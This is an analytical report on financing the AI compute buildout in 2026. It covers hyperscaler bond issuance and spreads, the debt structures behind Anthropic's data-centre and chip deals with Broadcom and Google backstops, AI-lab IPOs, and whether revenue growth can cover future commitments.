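The hyperscalers have filled most of the gap with bonds. They had sold $279 billion of them by early December 2026, more than two and a half times the total for 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Channel NewsAsia's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. A month earlier, Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026) put the figure higher, at $370.7 billion, so the two counts must include different bonds. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for 35 per cent of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. The 2026 share fits the lower count better. By late October Amazon was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026).

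Bond investors who have doubts about a borrower demand a larger spread, the extra yield above a safe benchmark such as government bonds. Spreads rose for nearly all AI borrowers in the autumn of 2026, but by very different amounts.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
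| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

The four richest hyperscalers can evidently still borrow. Investors ordered more than €17 billion of bonds when Alphabet sold €6 billion in November, according to Reuters' *Meta sells first bonds in euros, raises €9 billion*. But even these companies now have to plan their sales carefully. El Balad's *ميتا تكشف تحولا في سوق ديون التكنولوجيا*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes how Meta sold bonds on the day of the American midterm elections, which companies normally avoid, because it thought waiting was riskier. Its bankers had spoken to about 500 investors over two days. Meta paid 2.2 percentage points more than the US government on its longest bonds, and told investors it would not sell more unsecured bonds before the second quarter of 2027. Microsoft had just sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in dollars since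 2017, and the companies were trying not to compete for the same investors in the same week.

Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the strain to pass. He manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debts have risen by $365 billion and their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by $323 billion, so their debts have grown only slightly faster than their ability to repay. Brill expects them to spend about $200 billion more than their cash flow in 2027 and to have a surplus again by 2029.

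That surplus depends partly on capital expenditure growing more slowly. In the future Brill describes, the hyperscalers stay solvent because they stop expanding as fast as the largest compute forecasts require. If they kept up that pace, the $2.8 trillion a year from outside would be about one and a half times all the bonds that American companies with good credit ratings sold in the first ten months of 2026, itself a record. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the industry would need about $1.6 trillion a year from outside, still most of that market. It would be hard to fit this much extra borrowing into four years, although the bond market can grow. Hyperscalers made up only about 3 per cent of the main American indices of such bonds in September, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026).

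### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

AI labs have short histories and little or no profit, so they cannot borrow as hyperscalers do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines how Anthropic got round this. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings to house them.

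The money buys systems that use Google TPUs, supplied through Broadcom, and draw more than 1 GW. Much of it is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers. Funds managed by Apollo led the deal, with Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for this one transaction, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment securing it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

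The debt has three tranches, which differ in who gets paid first and in whether Broadcom has promised to help.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 investors, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks sold for 60 per cent of that, or $20.7 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive all of it, Broadcom would pay them another $9.3 billion, and the B investors would lose everything. If the racks sold for 90 per cent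 instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would get back about $1 billion.

The backstop saves at most the 2.75 percentage point gap between A2 and B, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, because A2 investors also benefit from being repaid first. Epoch AI gives more weight to the B tranche itself, since it shows that some investors would rely on Anthropic and its racks without Broadcom's help.

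The buildings are financed in the same way, but through different companies. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build a data centre and then leases it to Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. The last column of the table below shows each site's debt divided by its IT capacity.

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Debt | Debt per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
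| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 billion |

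The average is close to the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for land, buildings and power equipment. The developers at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy have probably put in more of their own money or are building more cheaply.

Google supports all five projects in case Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, it can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Google's support starts only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75 per cent interest, which Epoch AI thinks partly reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

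Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what limits frontier compute in the near term. Much of the money was arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so it should now be able to borrow much more. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion financing as the first deal on a platform meant to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028.

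### What a higher interest rate costs

The yearly payment on a loan of *P*, repaid in equal amounts over *n* years at an interest rate *r*, is

$$A = \frac{P\,r}{1 - (1+r)^{-n}}$$

Repaying $35 billion over five years takes about $8.3 billion a year at 5.75 per cent and $8.9 billion at 8.5 per cent, a difference of 8 per cent. The interest rate has little effect on the payment because most of it repays the $35 billion itself. Even at 17.5 per cent, roughly what CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded in early December, the payment would be $11.1 billion a year, about a third more than at 5.75 per cent.

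A lab whose revenue is multiplying can absorb that, but a cloud company renting out a gigawatt can't. Its rental income, estimated earlier at $10 billion to $12 billion a year, also has to cover the building and the electricity.

Interest rates matter more for buildings, because their owners repay over longer periods. On a 20-year loan, a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 8 per cent increases the yearly payment by 27 per cent, and owners often cannot pass this on to tenants because a long lease already fixes the rent. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, a Morgan Stanley strategist says yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5 per cent at the beginning of 2026 to nearly 7 per cent in November. She thinks such bonds become much harder to issue as borrowing costs approach 8 per cent.

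For the chips, then, getting a loan at all may matter more than the interest rate. Lenders often respond to risk by lending less instead of charging more. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to the most it could lend to the sector. It can free up room by selling existing loans or passing on their risk, but this can take five months. Some insurers that share the risk of these loans had reached their own limits months earlier. Borrowers can't get past such limits by offering to pay a higher rate.

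### Would it work for everyone?

Anthropic is an unusually good borrower. It reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and half of that came in the third quarter. Investors who lent to the company when it was much smaller were right about its growth. Their willingness to lend is weak evidence of how they would treat a lab whose revenue only doubled.

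They also lent in a rising market. Epoch AI published its case in August, and the sell-off in AI debt began in October. By November at least 18 data-centre financings had yields above 10 per cent, and Bloomberg had interviewed more than 30 people involved in such deals, who all said that raising money had become much harder within months.

The backstops have a more basic weakness. Broadcom and Google profit from the sales they support, so they have a reason to help but also a reason to take more risk than an outsider would. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of cash for some of Anthropic's lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. The interest is 9 per cent and accumulates instead of being paid in cash, according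 to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. Google can likewise tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so the terms get worse when Anthropic would be least able to afford it.

Losses would probably also come at the same time. The most likely reason for a lab to default is weak demand for AI, which would also lower the price of used chips. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA says TPUs may be especially hard to lease again because fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's chips. Broadcom would then have to pay lenders for racks of little value while its own chip sales were falling. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that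 supplier guarantees may reduce the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the financial system as a whole.

The most direct reply to Epoch AI comes from an analyst at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, who told Bloomberg that the difficulty may soon be finding investors who will take on more risk from "the same handful of investment-grade backstop providers". The planned 20 GW platform could quickly make this a problem. At the price of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would cost nearly $700 billion, and Broadcom's maximum liability in that deal was 84 per cent of the debt. On the same terms, Broadcom would have to promise about $580 billion, although it would owe less at any one time because its exposure falls as the labs pay their leases.

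Good evidence also supports Epoch AI's position, including a deal announced during the sell-off. On 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced a second deal for Anthropic, worth $63 billion, for equipment due from 2027. If the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. If the full $63 billion were outstanding and the equipment fetched $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $25.7 billion and the lenders would lose $17.3 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, or 68 per cent of the total, so lenders accepted a larger share of the risk than in the first deal.

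Investors have so far penalised Broadcom only mildly for these promises. Its bonds have the highest median spread of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined, but it is only 1.23 percentage points. Epoch AI limited its conclusion to the near term, and that conclusion looks right for the next year or two of Anthropic's growth. The case is much weaker evidence about 2029 and 2030, when the industry would need to raise trillions of dollars a year.

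### Borrowers without a rich backer

The title of the partner article mentioned earlier, *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, describes the position of smaller cloud companies. They have an interest in saying so because they want cheaper loans, but evidence from the credit market supports the claim. CoreWeave said in November that it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at current yields through 2027. It expected to pay only 7 to 7.5 per cent on its next loan, less than half the unsecured rate, because its Nvidia chips would secure the loan. That loan would cover more than 90 per cent of the spending it was for.

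A good tenant also helps, though less than it used to. Over three months, spreads rose by 0.61 percentage points on the bonds of Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 2.9 points on bonds for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave rents. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, still had to make large concessions to sell its bonds. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* reports that CleanSpark offered 7.875 per cent interest and sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The discount itself cost the company only about $35 million.

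Lenders worry particularly about construction delays. Some tenants can cancel if a site is more than three months late, and one hedge fund told Bloomberg it turned down a deal for that reason. The largest sites have often missed their forecast dates by that much. In the autumn Oracle sent the developer of its huge New Mexico site a notice seeking to defer payments because the power was late. People familiar with the $18 billion loan said Oracle would still have to pay its rent, but the notice made banks examine their other contracts more closely.

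Few projects are known to have stopped for lack of money so far. In early October no developer had yet withdrawn a major deal because of weak demand. AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy then pulled or paused their stock-market listings within a week, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026). Investors doubted that Firmus could meet its revenue projections while carrying about $30 billion of debt. QTS, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone, cut a debt sale from $800 million to $300 million because it refused to pay a much higher yield, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*. But QTS wanted the money to replace a bank loan, which it can keep.

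Data-centre developers also raised far more risky debt in 2026 than ever before. They sold $37 billion of high-yield bonds, which have low credit ratings, up from $8.6 billion in 2025, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026). The autumn's tighter credit therefore seems to have changed who can build, and on what terms, more than how much the industry builds. While chips are scarce, a richer company will usually buy any that a weaker one cannot afford.

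### New shares

Shareholders can fund ventures that lenders avoid as too risky, because shareholders' gains are not capped if the company succeeds. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling equity in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June.

Anthropic's offering in November was larger than SpaceX's and came at a worse time, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down more than 11 per cent since early October. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, a figure that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms. The founders received nearly $2 billion of this for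 their own shares. A private sale of another $26 billion brought the total to more than $107 billion. The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading.

Suppliers again provided part of the money, as the buyers in the private sale included Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. But most of it came from the public, and the fundraising is the best evidence that investors will still fund AI in a falling market, at least when the company is growing this fast. The sum would buy about 2 GW of data centres outright, and would finance much more capacity if used as the basis for borrowing and leasing.

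Oracle, whose debts are large compared with its cash flow, sold about $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds in early November. Companies in its position can sell shares to reassure lenders, but this leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the business.

### Revenue has to pay for it in the end

Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, before its share sale, so it can meet these payments for well over a year even if revenue stops growing.

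The later payments are harder to meet. About half of the total is due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That leaves nearly $120 billion a year from late 2027. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about three quarters just to cover these payments. Its customers have made no comparable promises, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

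OpenAI has a similar mismatch on a larger scale. Stargate's planned budget is as much as $125 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualised revenue had only just passed $25 billion in February 2026. The $110 billion it raised would cover less than a year of Stargate's construction. However, partners such as Oracle borrow to build the sites and OpenAI pays them over many years, so OpenAI's funding needs show up in Oracle's accounts. Société Générale led a $7.1 billion loan for the first Stargate site, and banks lent another $56 billion for three more Oracle projects. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe the debt but receive no rent, which helps explain why Oracle's spreads have risen so much more than those of the other hyperscalers.

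At $50 billion per gigawatt, Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year, about 24 times what Anthropic raised in its record share sale.

Bain estimated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power customers would want, and that it would fall $800 billion short even after allowing for what companies save by using AI. Revenue has since grown very quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's February figure gives somewhat over $90 billion for the two labs.

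If AI revenue is about $100 billion a year at the end of 2026, it has to grow about 2.1-fold a year to reach $2 trillion in four years. Reaching the $1.2 trillion that Bain expected requires 1.9-fold annual growth. Leading AI companies have been growing about threefold a year, so growth could slow a good deal and revenue would still reach $2 trillion. The $100 billion figure is rough, since it leaves out other AI companies and uses an old figure for OpenAI. Sales at Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses together rose 55.7 per cent in the third quarter, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), but these sales can't simply be added to the total, because some of the money had already been counted as the labs' revenue before they spent it on compute.

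Data centres that open at the end of 2030 will need most of their money only from late 2028, so investors can decide in stages. By then lenders will know whether Anthropic has made about two years of lease payments and what used TPU racks sell for. If Anthropic has paid, that record should attract more lenders, as Epoch AI expects. But if a large tenant defaulted in 2027 or 2028, lenders would probably pull back from many projects at once, while developers were trying to raise money for the sites due in 2030.
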